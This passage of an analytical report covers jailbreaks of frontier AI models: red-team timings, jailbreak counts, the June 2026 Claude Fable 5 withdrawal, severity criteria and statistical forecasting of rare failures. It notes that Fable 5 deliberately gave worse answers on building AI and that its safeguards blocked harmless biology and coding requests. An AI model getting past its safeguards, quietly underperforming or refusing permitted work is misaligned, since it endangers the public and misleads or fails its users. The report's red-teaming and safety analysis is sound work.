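The blanks at the bottom of the table are hard to interpret. Searches for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 by name turned up no public jailbreak, but the blanks for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon rest on a general news search and mean very little. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. That may be right, but the evidence comes from the company's own testing programme. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI initially limited the model to businesses, so hobbyists could not try to jailbreak it at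 launch. Journalists may also be less interested in jailbreaks than they were when the first ones appeared.

### Why the table is a poor base rate

The table can't be used to estimate what share of new models are jailbroken within, say, two days of launch, mainly because the cases in it depend on who reports jailbreaks and why.

Many of the claims come from AI security companies, which get good publicity from breaking a flagship model. Pliny also has a reputation to keep up, with a public collection of jailbreaks that more than 10,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub have starred. NeuralTrust, Tenable and SPLX may all have done exactly what they said. But a company that spends launch day attacking a model and fails is unlikely to issue a press release about it, so failed attempts mostly don't reach the news.

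Fame also affects how soon jailbreaks are found, because security firms and reporters watch an OpenAI flagship launch much more closely than a small developer's minor update. If no jailbreak is reported after a quiet launch, the reason may be that nobody tried to find one.

Other biases make jailbreaks look rarer than they are. A criminal who finds a jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret, since publicity would get it fixed. A responsible researcher may tell only the developer. Neither jailbreak would appear in the table.

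These claims are also hard to check. To prove that a model gave instructions for making a nerve agent, a researcher would have to show someone the instructions. Researchers are right to withhold them from the public, but everyone else then has to take their word for it. AIM Intelligence made the most frightening claim in the table, and outsiders can hardly judge whether the model's answer was correct, vague, or nonsense.

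A count of jailbreaks gives one answer about a petrol bomb the same weight as a method that unlocks all of a model's information about biological weapons. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has released the first version of a framework for grading how severe a jailbreak is. The framework covers cybersecurity safeguards, so it would not yet help anyone compare these two cases.

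A proper base rate would require the same attackers to spend the same effort on each launch in a list chosen in advance, and to report their failures. FAR.AI's comparison comes closest. FAR.AI drew on more than 60 publicly documented techniques and ran 1,500 attacks against each of four models, in five areas such as biological and cyber threats. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak only if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. Random combinations of the techniques produced 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Combinations guided by experts produced another 385 and 231, respectively.

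FAR.AI also reported that finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it had spent over $14,200 without finding one. Launch-day headlines might not have shown this difference.

### How long does an expert need?

The British government's AI Security Institute times how long expert red-teamers take to find a universal jailbreak in a model, one that reliably gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. This is more informative than the date of the first claimed jailbreak.

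The best-known result comes from the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which compares two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. In tests of biological misuse, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the first system, but more than seven hours to develop a new jailbreak for the second, about a fortyfold increase. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

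The institute still broke the second model, as it had every system it had tested. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, was pleased with the progress but thought that developers were "a long way from cracking it". In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) explained that his team keeps devising more sophisticated attacks as defences improve. If so, hours of effort may understate the progress, because seven hours of attacks by a better-equipped team is a harder test than it would have been a year before.

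The time taken to find a jailbreak is a rough measure, as Davies said, because a single search can succeed quickly by luck. The institute points out that it also doesn't show whether a novice could use the model's answer.

The institute's newer figures don't fit the trend neatly. A May 2026 New York Times report, republished by The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, says the red team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The reporter also watched the team get an anthrax recipe from a chatbot that the Times agreed not to name. The model in the six-hour test was probably GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer, multi-step tasks.

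The older seven-hour figure was for biology and the newer six-hour figure was for hacking, which companies had defended less well, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that progress had stalled. If hacking requests took minutes on earlier models, six hours would be a large improvement. Only repeated tests of the same kind of request would show whether defenses had improved.

No time to jailbreak has been published for GPT-5.6 Sol. The only source is Callahan (2026), *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6 Inherited the Ability to Find and Exploit*, which reports second-hand that the institute found universal jailbreaks again. This is weak evidence, but it is compatible with FAR.AI finding none. FAR.AI tested methods that were already public and called its standard "a floor, not a ceiling", whereas the institute's experts invent new ones. A model can easily resist every published method and still fail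 against one that somebody devises in a day. This may also explain why Claude Fable 5 passed FAR.AI's tests in July after being jailbroken in June, although Anthropic may have fixed the fault in between.

### Why are launches still jailbroken on the first day?

Developers guard against some kinds of misuse more than others. Davies described one model on which a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours, while one for other kinds of harmful request took about ten minutes. He thinks this explains why a model can look very secure in its system card, the developer's report on its safety tests, and then appear all over Twitter saying something vile. The system card emphasises the defences the company worked hardest on. People posting on launch day can pick whichever request is easiest, and a screenshot of an easy jailbreak looks much like a screenshot of a hard one.

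Some of this unevenness is sensible, because biological weapons could kill vastly more people than petrol bombs. The AI Security Institute also notes that topics with few harmless uses may be easier to defend. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make anthrax more deadly, but programmers routinely ask about security flaws, so strictly blocking those questions would produce many more false positives.

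The time needed to jailbreak a model also varies by developer. Davies said the latest models from different companies might take anywhere from 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak. An attacker who only wants an answer can use the model with the weakest safeguards that can provide it, so one company's strong safeguards do little if another company's model will answer the same request.

Counting the days until the first jailbreak claim can hide large improvements in safeguards. An expert could find a universal jailbreak on launch day whether the work takes ten minutes or seven hours, so safeguards could become forty times harder to break without changing the date of the first claim. Attackers can also reuse methods that worked on the previous model. The same NeuralTrust researchers broke Grok 4 in two days and GPT-5 in one, using a method they had already developed.

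Developers learn from old attacks too, which is one reason serious jailbreaks now take more effort to find. OpenAI says it reproduces the jailbreaks people report, fixes them and tests again. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it also used over 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years of work for a single AI chip, on an automatic search for universal jailbreaks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI checked that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing no longer worked. If these accounts are accurate, people who post jailbreaks on launch day help make the next model harder to break, even when their jailbreaks are fairly trivial.

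Models don't automatically become harder to jailbreak as they get more capable. The AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a hard science test with how well they withstood attacks in a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes most of the difference to how much work companies do on their defences.

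A new model can even be easier to jailbreak than the one it replaces. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported the November launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, the latest in the table. OpenAI's system card, which Mowshowitz reviewed in detail in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports "regressions in jailbreak resistance". OpenAI responded by making the two GPT-6.2 models refuse more high-risk requests. As a result, both are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI's own tests found the weakness before launch, and the public seems to have played no part.

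The hours also measure only the time it takes to find a jailbreak. Using a published one may take minutes, as the institute's first test showed. Once a universal jailbreak that took an expert seven hours to find is published, anyone could copy and paste it until the developer fixes it.

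## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was jailbroken and withdrawn in June 2026?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and withdrew it that Friday evening, after researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak and the US government restricted access to the model. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a stricter safety classifier. Anthropic says the jailbreak was minor, but the government treated it as a threat to national security. Outsiders have seen too little of the evidence to tell who is right.

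### What did testers find before the launch?

Fable 5 belonged to a class of models that Anthropic had recently thought too dangerous for general use. In April the company gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In June Anthropic launched a new model in two forms. Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of vetted partners in a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was the same model with the safeguards on, and anyone could use it.

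Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the cybersecurity safeguards. A probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a safety classifier. If the system blocks a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its own teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had red-teamed the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Its launch announcement, quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*, said that an external bug bounty had found no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours.

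The bounty included a private competition, in which red-teamers attacked Fable 5 itself, and a public one, in which they attacked similar safeguards on Opus 4.8. The public competition had drawn about 100,000 attempts by 5 June. Most of the red-teaming used tasks such as developing ransomware or breaking into a target system. Anthropic picked tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failed attack would probably be due to the safeguards rather than the model's lack of skill.

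Although no universal jailbreak was known, testers had found narrower ones. Within a few hours, the AI Security Institute's red team got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. In about two more days, it extended the method to longer tasks in which the model acts on its own. The model sometimes completed several malicious steps, but the team couldn't reliably get it to carry out a whole attack. The institute warned that it had been short of time and was still adapting its methods, so these times shouldn't be compared with its results for other models. It was still testing when Fable 5 came out.

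Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 knowing that experts could get past its safeguards to some extent, and published the institute's findings on launch day.

### From launch to withdrawal

Pliny the Liberator, who had jailbroken many of OpenAI's models, claimed, apparently within two days of the launch, that he had bypassed Fable 5's restrictions too. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, he posted screenshots and said he had obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

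Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak. It told SecurityWeek that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 (perhaps Opus 4.8 had taken over) and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also said that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, and that this doesn't disable the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) assumed that someone had bypassed the restriction. Nobody independent seems to have checked the answers.

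Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that offers Anthropic's models through its cloud business, made the report that led to the withdrawal. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

On Friday officials spent hours trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing an unexplained national security threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check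 users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

The government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, from DeepLearning.AI (whose founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board), quotes commerce secretary Howard Lutnick as writing of "significant progress" in the talks. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access the next day. Fable 5 had been available for just over three days and then unavailable for nearly three weeks.

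### How serious was the jailbreak?

The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model Anthropic tried, even the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, an attacker would have gained nothing by jailbreaking Fable 5.

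Officials said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", and people familiar with the report told Axios that Amazon had reached parts of the Mythos model that threatened national security. One source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic's attitude, saying "this would have never happened" if the company had moved to fix the fault or pause access.

No one disputes that Anthropic kept the model online until the order came, but it is less clear whether the company refused to fix the fault. Ninety minutes is enough time to switch a model off but hardly enough to train and test a new classifier, and Anthropic says the government had given it only verbal evidence. But the company plainly didn't think there was much to fix, and in its statement that night it called the episode a misunderstanding.

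I think Anthropic and officials mainly disagreed about what to measure. Anthropic measured what the researchers had got out of Fable 5, while officials seem to have worried about what the underlying model could do without its safeguards. One official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other models as threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On that view, it matters little that Haiku could write the same exploit, because no jailbreak could get Mythos-level attacks out of Haiku.

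The official view has some support. The AI Security Institute had taken only about two days to turn a limited jailbreak into a more dangerous one, so a small gap in the safeguards may be a sign of a larger one. But Anthropic says this technique exposed no Mythos-level abilities, and nobody has publicly shown otherwise.

On 12 June, Anthropic mentioned only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it acknowledged the exploit code but still described the work as routine and defensive. In a later post on what Fable 5's classifiers should block, it listed exploit development as high-risk. So the one answer that contained exploit code may have been something the safeguards were supposed to stop, even if it was useless to an attacker.

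### What did outside experts think?

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. In her firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. She thought the researchers had got the model to do ordinary defensive work, which companies need to repair their software. She argued that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would only make the model worse at defence.

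Moussouris saw the report because Anthropic chose her, so she isn't quite neutral. But she told The Atlantic, in a passage reposted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), that the company wasn't paying her. She also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, whose order she was criticising.

Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models were very good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws. Many of them used other models for this work every day, which gives their opinion some weight. They were less able to judge the jailbreak itself because, by Moussouris's account, her colleagues hadn't read the report.

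Amazon does not seem to have published its report, and it declined to discuss its dealings with the government. Kahn noted that it was unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards or when it first contacted Anthropic. It is also unclear whether the other five companies had found jailbreaks themselves or were repeating Amazon's warning, which would be much weaker evidence. CNAS wrote that researchers at several other companies had reportedly jailbroken the model too, but Axios mentioned only the companies' calls, and Anthropic understood that the government had received just one potential jailbreak.

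Politics may also have played a part. The administration was in a long-running conflict with Anthropic, and an unnamed source told Axios that officials saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat".

### The repair and its price

Before the model returned, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier for the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the answer isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique. According to the company, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That assessment of the old safeguards seems inconsistent with the emergency order, but CAISI doesn't seem to have published its results.

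Anthropic admitted that the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging, but gave no figure. Moussouris had said that any fix would hinder defenders, and she seems to have been right about that. On 2 July she published a follow-up titled "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders". Some users complained that the model had got worse since June, with more restrictions on coding and blocks on even basic biology questions.

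### Overblocking

Users had complained about false positives from the first day. According to the open letter, the safeguards were so aggressive that security professionals joked about them at the launch. On 12 June, Anthropic cited the complaints as evidence that the safeguards were strong.

Overblocking only partly fits the definition of a failure, because Anthropic meant to do it. Its classifiers have a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that they block in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected fewer harmless requests to fall back to Opus 4.8 as testing continued.

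Anthropic estimated at launch that the safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. That figure includes requests the safeguards were right to block, so it isn't the false positive rate. It also doesn't show how much the rate varied between users. Someone using Fable 5 to plan holidays might never have seen a fallback, but a biology student would have seen them constantly, because Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked.

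On 7 August Anthropic relaxed the biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. People can now get help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

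The change came about eight weeks after launch, and it is unclear how much the complaints contributed. Anthropic had always intended to narrow the block, and it credits feedback from experts inside and outside the company. It defends the early release by saying that waiting for a better classifier would have kept the model from everyone for weeks or months. Releasing early seems a reasonable trade for people who don't ask about biology.

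Anthropic changed another safeguard much faster. *Behold Mythos!*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reported that at launch Fable 5 deliberately gave worse answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI. This was controversial, and by 11 June Anthropic had replaced the practice with a fallback to an Opus model. Public criticism probably contributed to the change.

### Grading a jailbreak

There was no agreed way to rate how severe the Amazon jailbreak was, so Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, proposed four criteria. The table applies them to this case as far as the public evidence allows.

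| Criterion | When a jailbreak scores high | The Amazon jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It gives attackers abilities that other available tools don't | Zero if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right; higher if it exposed Mythos-level skills |
| Breadth | One technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | Probably low: several vulnerabilities, but exploit code for only one |
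| Ease of weaponization | The model does most of the work, within a try or two | Probably middling: a simple technique, but the researchers also had to do work by hand |
| Discoverability | Anyone can look the technique up or easily stumble on it | Probably high: it was simple, and accounts of it were public within days |

In the fuller draft, which Anthropic published after the model's return, an assessor scores each criterion and adds the scores to reach a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor may raise the level if the scores seem to understate the danger, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0.

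By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline would rate level 0, and the other three rows of the table wouldn't matter. Anthropic wrote this rule just after a dispute in which it had argued that other models could do the same, so the rule unsurprisingly favours its side.

There is still a decent case for the rule. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed it just before then would have greatly helped attackers. Every scanner now detects it, so the same answer from the same model would give them nothing new.

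The baseline includes other companies' models. If five widely available models will all help with an attack, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a sixth scores zero, even though the world is more dangerous than it would be if none of them helped. The scale measures what one jailbreak adds, so it is useful for deciding whether to withdraw one model but of little use for judging the overall danger.

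CNAS proposed different criteria. The government would judge a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works on, how dangerous the resulting answers are, how many people can obtain the jailbreak, and its "depth". A jailbreak has more depth if it works on long tasks that the model carries out by itself, not just on single questions. Anthropic's draft has no separate score for depth. CNAS also wanted CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models. Doing so would have tested the central claim in this dispute, and would probably have taken less than three weeks.

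Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compared the idea to CVSS, the standard scoring system for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic still called its version an early draft when it published the details, and no later Anthropic version has turned up. The Frontier Model Forum's severity framework may well have developed from this draft.

Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. A claim that somebody had done so by 24 July remains unconfirmed, because searches found neither the original claim nor a response from Anthropic.

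### Did the public find the fault?

Amazon's researchers had more access than the public. According to Luta Security, they had tested Mythos 5, which ordinary customers couldn't use, as well as Fable 5. Anthropic could presumably have asked Amazon to attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but it isn't public whether it did. If a large partner could have found the jailbreak in a private preview, Anthropic didn't need to release the model publicly to learn about it.

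The release may still have helped expose the jailbreak. Amazon reported it two days after the launch, and perhaps its researchers only took an interest once customers could use the model. Anthropic had also asked outside firms to break the safeguards thoroughly enough to complete whole attacks, so its earlier testers may not have been looking for this kind of weakness. A team trying to build ransomware might not report a weakness that any cheaper model shares.

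It is also unclear whether Amazon discovered anything new. The AI Security Institute had already got Fable 5 to answer questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, though whether it used a similar technique isn't public. If the two jailbreaks count as the same fault, the time to discovery was zero, because Anthropic reported the Institute's jailbreak on launch day. If they count separately, the time for Amazon's was about three days, measured to 12 June, when the public first heard of it.

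Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Apart from Pliny's disputed screenshots, users mostly reported that the model wouldn't answer harmless questions. They needed no skill to notice this and, unlike someone who gets a false answer, could tell at once that something had gone wrong.

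## Why can millions of users find faults that testers miss?

Users find faults that testers miss partly because there are many more users than testers. Probably more important, users use a system in more varied ways, and some of them are determined to break it. Numbers matter less because a developer can generate test conversations by computer, or estimate from a small test how often a rare fault will occur.

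### How rare faults show up in large numbers

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in a million, and that one conversation has no effect on the next. If p is the probability of failure in a single conversation, the probability that n conversations all go well is (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at one in a million, even a fairly large test of 50,000 conversations has only about a 5% chance of revealing the fault. If the public then has ten million conversations on the first day, the expected number of failures is ten, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 22,000. Spread evenly over the day, those conversations would produce a failure about every two and a half hours. Testers would have needed about three million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

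A failure is discovered only when somebody notices it. If only one in a hundred people who get the dangerous answer recognises the danger and posts about it, the average wait for a public report is ten days.

The developer doesn't know the failure rate p. It only knows that 50,000 test conversations went well, and wants to know how high p could still be. The usual approach is to find the p at which n test conversations would have a 5% chance of all going well, by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, log(1 − p) is very close to −p. So p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

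If testers run 50,000 conversations without a failure, the rule of three gives a maximum failure rate of 3/50,000, or 60 per million, at 95% confidence. With ten million public conversations a day, the true number of daily failures may well be zero, but the test can't rule out as many as 600. To lower that maximum to one failure a day, the developer would need thirty million conversations without a failure, which equals three days of public use.

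Software engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) cites a 1989 result that reducing a routine's failure rate to one in a billion takes about a billion tests.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen yet

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to learn more from a small test.

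Testers usually ask a model each question once and record whether it misbehaved. But a language model's answers vary by chance, so a question it refused in the test might get a dangerous answer once in every 5,000 attempts. The team calls this chance the question's *elicitation probability*. They can estimate it by asking the question many times, or calculate the chance of one particular answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each word in it. Even if the model refused every question in the test, these probabilities show which questions were most likely to get a dangerous answer.

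Much of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few worst questions. The worst of 100 questions is roughly a top-1% question, while the worst of 100,000 is a top-0.001% question, which a small test will probably not include. The team's idea was that the worst questions get worse at a regular rate as the sample grows, so a developer can measure the rate in a small sample and extend it. The method has four steps:

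1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every question in the test.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). A higher p still gets a higher score, but tiny probabilities no longer all look like zero.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, work out S, the share of test questions that score at least that high, and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative because fewer questions reach the higher scores.
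4. For a deployment of n questions, the worst should lie about where S = 1/n. Putting that into the line gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. Jones and colleagues assumed the Gumbel pattern, which produces this line.

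The risk can grow quickly, as an invented example shows. Suppose the worst of 100 questions causes a failure once in a million attempts (10^−6) and the worst of 1,000 causes one once in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk to two thirds of its size, and on the fitted line it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in the number of questions. The worst of 10,000 questions would then cause a failure about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A developer who had asked 1,000 questions once each would almost certainly have seen no failures.

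To test the method, the team had a language model write 100,000 questions meant to extract instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to predict the worst question among 10,000 to 90,000. When they went from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all settings. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been far off.

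The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is more dangerous than forecasting too high because it makes a developer feel safe. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one exact sentence, such as a specific instruction for making chlorine gas, because that takes little computation. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the team collected whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key ingredient. Their predictions of when the best question would work in more than half of attempts were correct 75% of the time.

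Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure across a whole deployment. The formula is the same as for the chatbot above, except that each question has its own probability:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This chance can be high even if no single question works often. Someone who keeps trying mediocre jailbreaks will eventually get an answer.

If forecasts like these hold up, a developer can predict rare failures without waiting for millions of users to find them. But the method assumes that later questions resemble the ones in the test. They did in the experiments, because the same model wrote all of them from the same instructions. Real attackers change their questions in response to the answers they get, and ordinary customers find new uses for a product, as the team acknowledges. The simulated deployments were also at most a thousand times larger than the tests,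 whereas real services handle billions of queries a day.

The developer also has to know what to look for. The garden centres could have used this method to forecast how often Marrow would recommend eating a poisonous plant, but only if someone there had thought of that danger. Even then, the forecast would have missed the laburnum answer if all the test questions had been in English.

### Do enough eyeballs make every bug shallow?

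Some users can meet a fault constantly while others never do, and an average failure rate doesn't show this difference. If Marrow almost always gets laburnum wrong in Welsh and never in English, English-speaking testers could have fifty million conversations without finding the fault, while a Welsh-speaking gardener might find it with her first question.

Programmers have argued for decades about how much a varied crowd helps. The best-known claim comes from Eric Raymond, who was trying to explain the success of Linux, an operating system whose source code anyone can read and change. "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," he wrote in *Release Early, Release Often*, part of an essay on open-source software. He named this Linus's Law, after Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds. He also put the claim more carefully, writing that with enough testers and co-developers, almost every problem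 will be pinned down quickly and the fix will be obvious to someone.

Raymond thought more users find more bugs because each one puts the program under a different kind of stress. Adding people raises the chance that one of them has the knowledge or tools that make the hardest bug easy for them, even though the bug itself is no simpler. He also noted that Linux contributors were not a random sample of the public, since they had cared enough about the program to learn how it worked and try to repair it.

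Raymond offered more argument than evidence. Linux was reliable, and he reasoned that something so complex, with so many people changing it, should have collapsed if his law were false. But he also said that Linux had a very talented person in charge.

His law covers both finding and fixing faults, but only the part about finding them seems to apply to language models. Raymond (2002) added in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* that bug reports from people who don't know the source code tend not to be very useful, because they describe only surface symptoms. Chatbot users are all in that position, and even the developers can't read a model's weights as they would read code. Screenshots of the laburnum answer show the company that it is wrong but not how to change the model, however many users send them.

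Microsoft's *Linus's Law aka Many Eyes Make All Bugs Shallow* (2006) objected that the claim is probably true only if qualified people inspect all parts of the code and intend to find security problems. Microsoft had a motive to object, since it sold closed-source software in competition with Linux, but the objection is a good one. In 2012 a programming error called Heartbleed got into OpenSSL, open-source encryption software that millions of websites relied on, and it stayed there for two years before anyone reported it publicly. OpenSSL was receiving about $2,000 a year in donations at the time, and hardly anyone was being paid to read its code.

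The software engineer Robert Glass called Linus's law a fallacy, because research on code review suggested that after the first two to four reviewers, each additional one finds far fewer bugs. But Idan Amit and Dror Feitelson found that Google's popular open-source projects had a 27% higher rate of bug fixes than its less popular ones. They took this as a sign that popularity helps people find bugs, because Google presumably doesn't write worse code for its popular projects.

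AI has recently found examples that support the critics. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, both of which are open source. PC Gamer's *Anthropic's new Claude Mythos AI model has apparently found thousands of vulnerabilities* quotes Anthropic as saying that the FFmpeg flaw had been "missed by every fuzzer and human who has reviewed the code". A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. The search that found the OpenBSD bug took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000, and found several dozen other problems.

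These bugs were plainly not shallow, although anyone could have read the code for years. They fit Raymond's explanation better than his slogan, because many similar reviewers had missed them before a very different kind of reviewer found them. By June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that roughly 50 organisations using the model had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. The total suggests that a small group with a new tool can find a great many flaws. It doesn't refute Raymond, because many of them may have been in private code that no crowd could have inspected.

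### Are new people worth more than extra hours?

Bug bounties provide better evidence than anecdotes about Linux, because the companies running them record who found what. Maillart and colleagues collected data on the rewards that 35 public bounty programmes on the website HackerOne had paid security researchers by February 2016.

They found that the number of bugs grew in proportion to the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10. A programme with twice as many researchers as another typically had about 2.1 times as many bugs, so the bugs showed no sign of running out as more people joined.

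However, a researcher's chance of finding a k-th bug in the same programme fell quickly, in proportion to k^−1.85. Across all the programmes together, it fell much more slowly, in proportion to k^−1.05. The table shows these chances relative to that of a first find, which is set at 100.

| A researcher's find | In one programme | Across all programmes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 100 |
| Second | 28 | 48 |
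| Fifth | 5 | 18 |
| Tenth | 1.4 | 9 |

Maillart and colleagues think this happens because each researcher's skills and habits of mind suit only some of the bugs in a program. Once she has found those, she would do better to look at different software. They therefore advise companies to focus on recruiting new researchers, even if the current ones have done well.

This is a plausible reading, but the data don't quite prove it. Nobody recorded how many hours the researchers spent. Later bugs paid more, but not enough to offset the falling odds of finding one, so a sensible researcher would often have moved on before running out of ideas. Each new programme that opened in a given month was also associated with roughly one fewer report to each existing programme, which suggests that researchers were leaving for easier targets. The steep fall in the table probably reflects both the limits of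 one person's skills and the incentive to move to another programme.

The link between more researchers and more bugs found has a similar problem. A programme with many easy bugs, or a famous name, would attract more researchers, so the extra people may not have caused all the extra finds.

Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, looked more directly at whether outsiders find different faults. They examined 25,358 security reports for Chromium, the open-source code behind Google's Chrome browser, and 6,066 for Firefox. In Chromium, Google's own staff and tools most often reported a program reading or writing outside its allotted block of memory, while outsiders most often reported a program using memory it had already given up. In both browsers, insiders and outsiders also reported faults in different components and of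 different severity.

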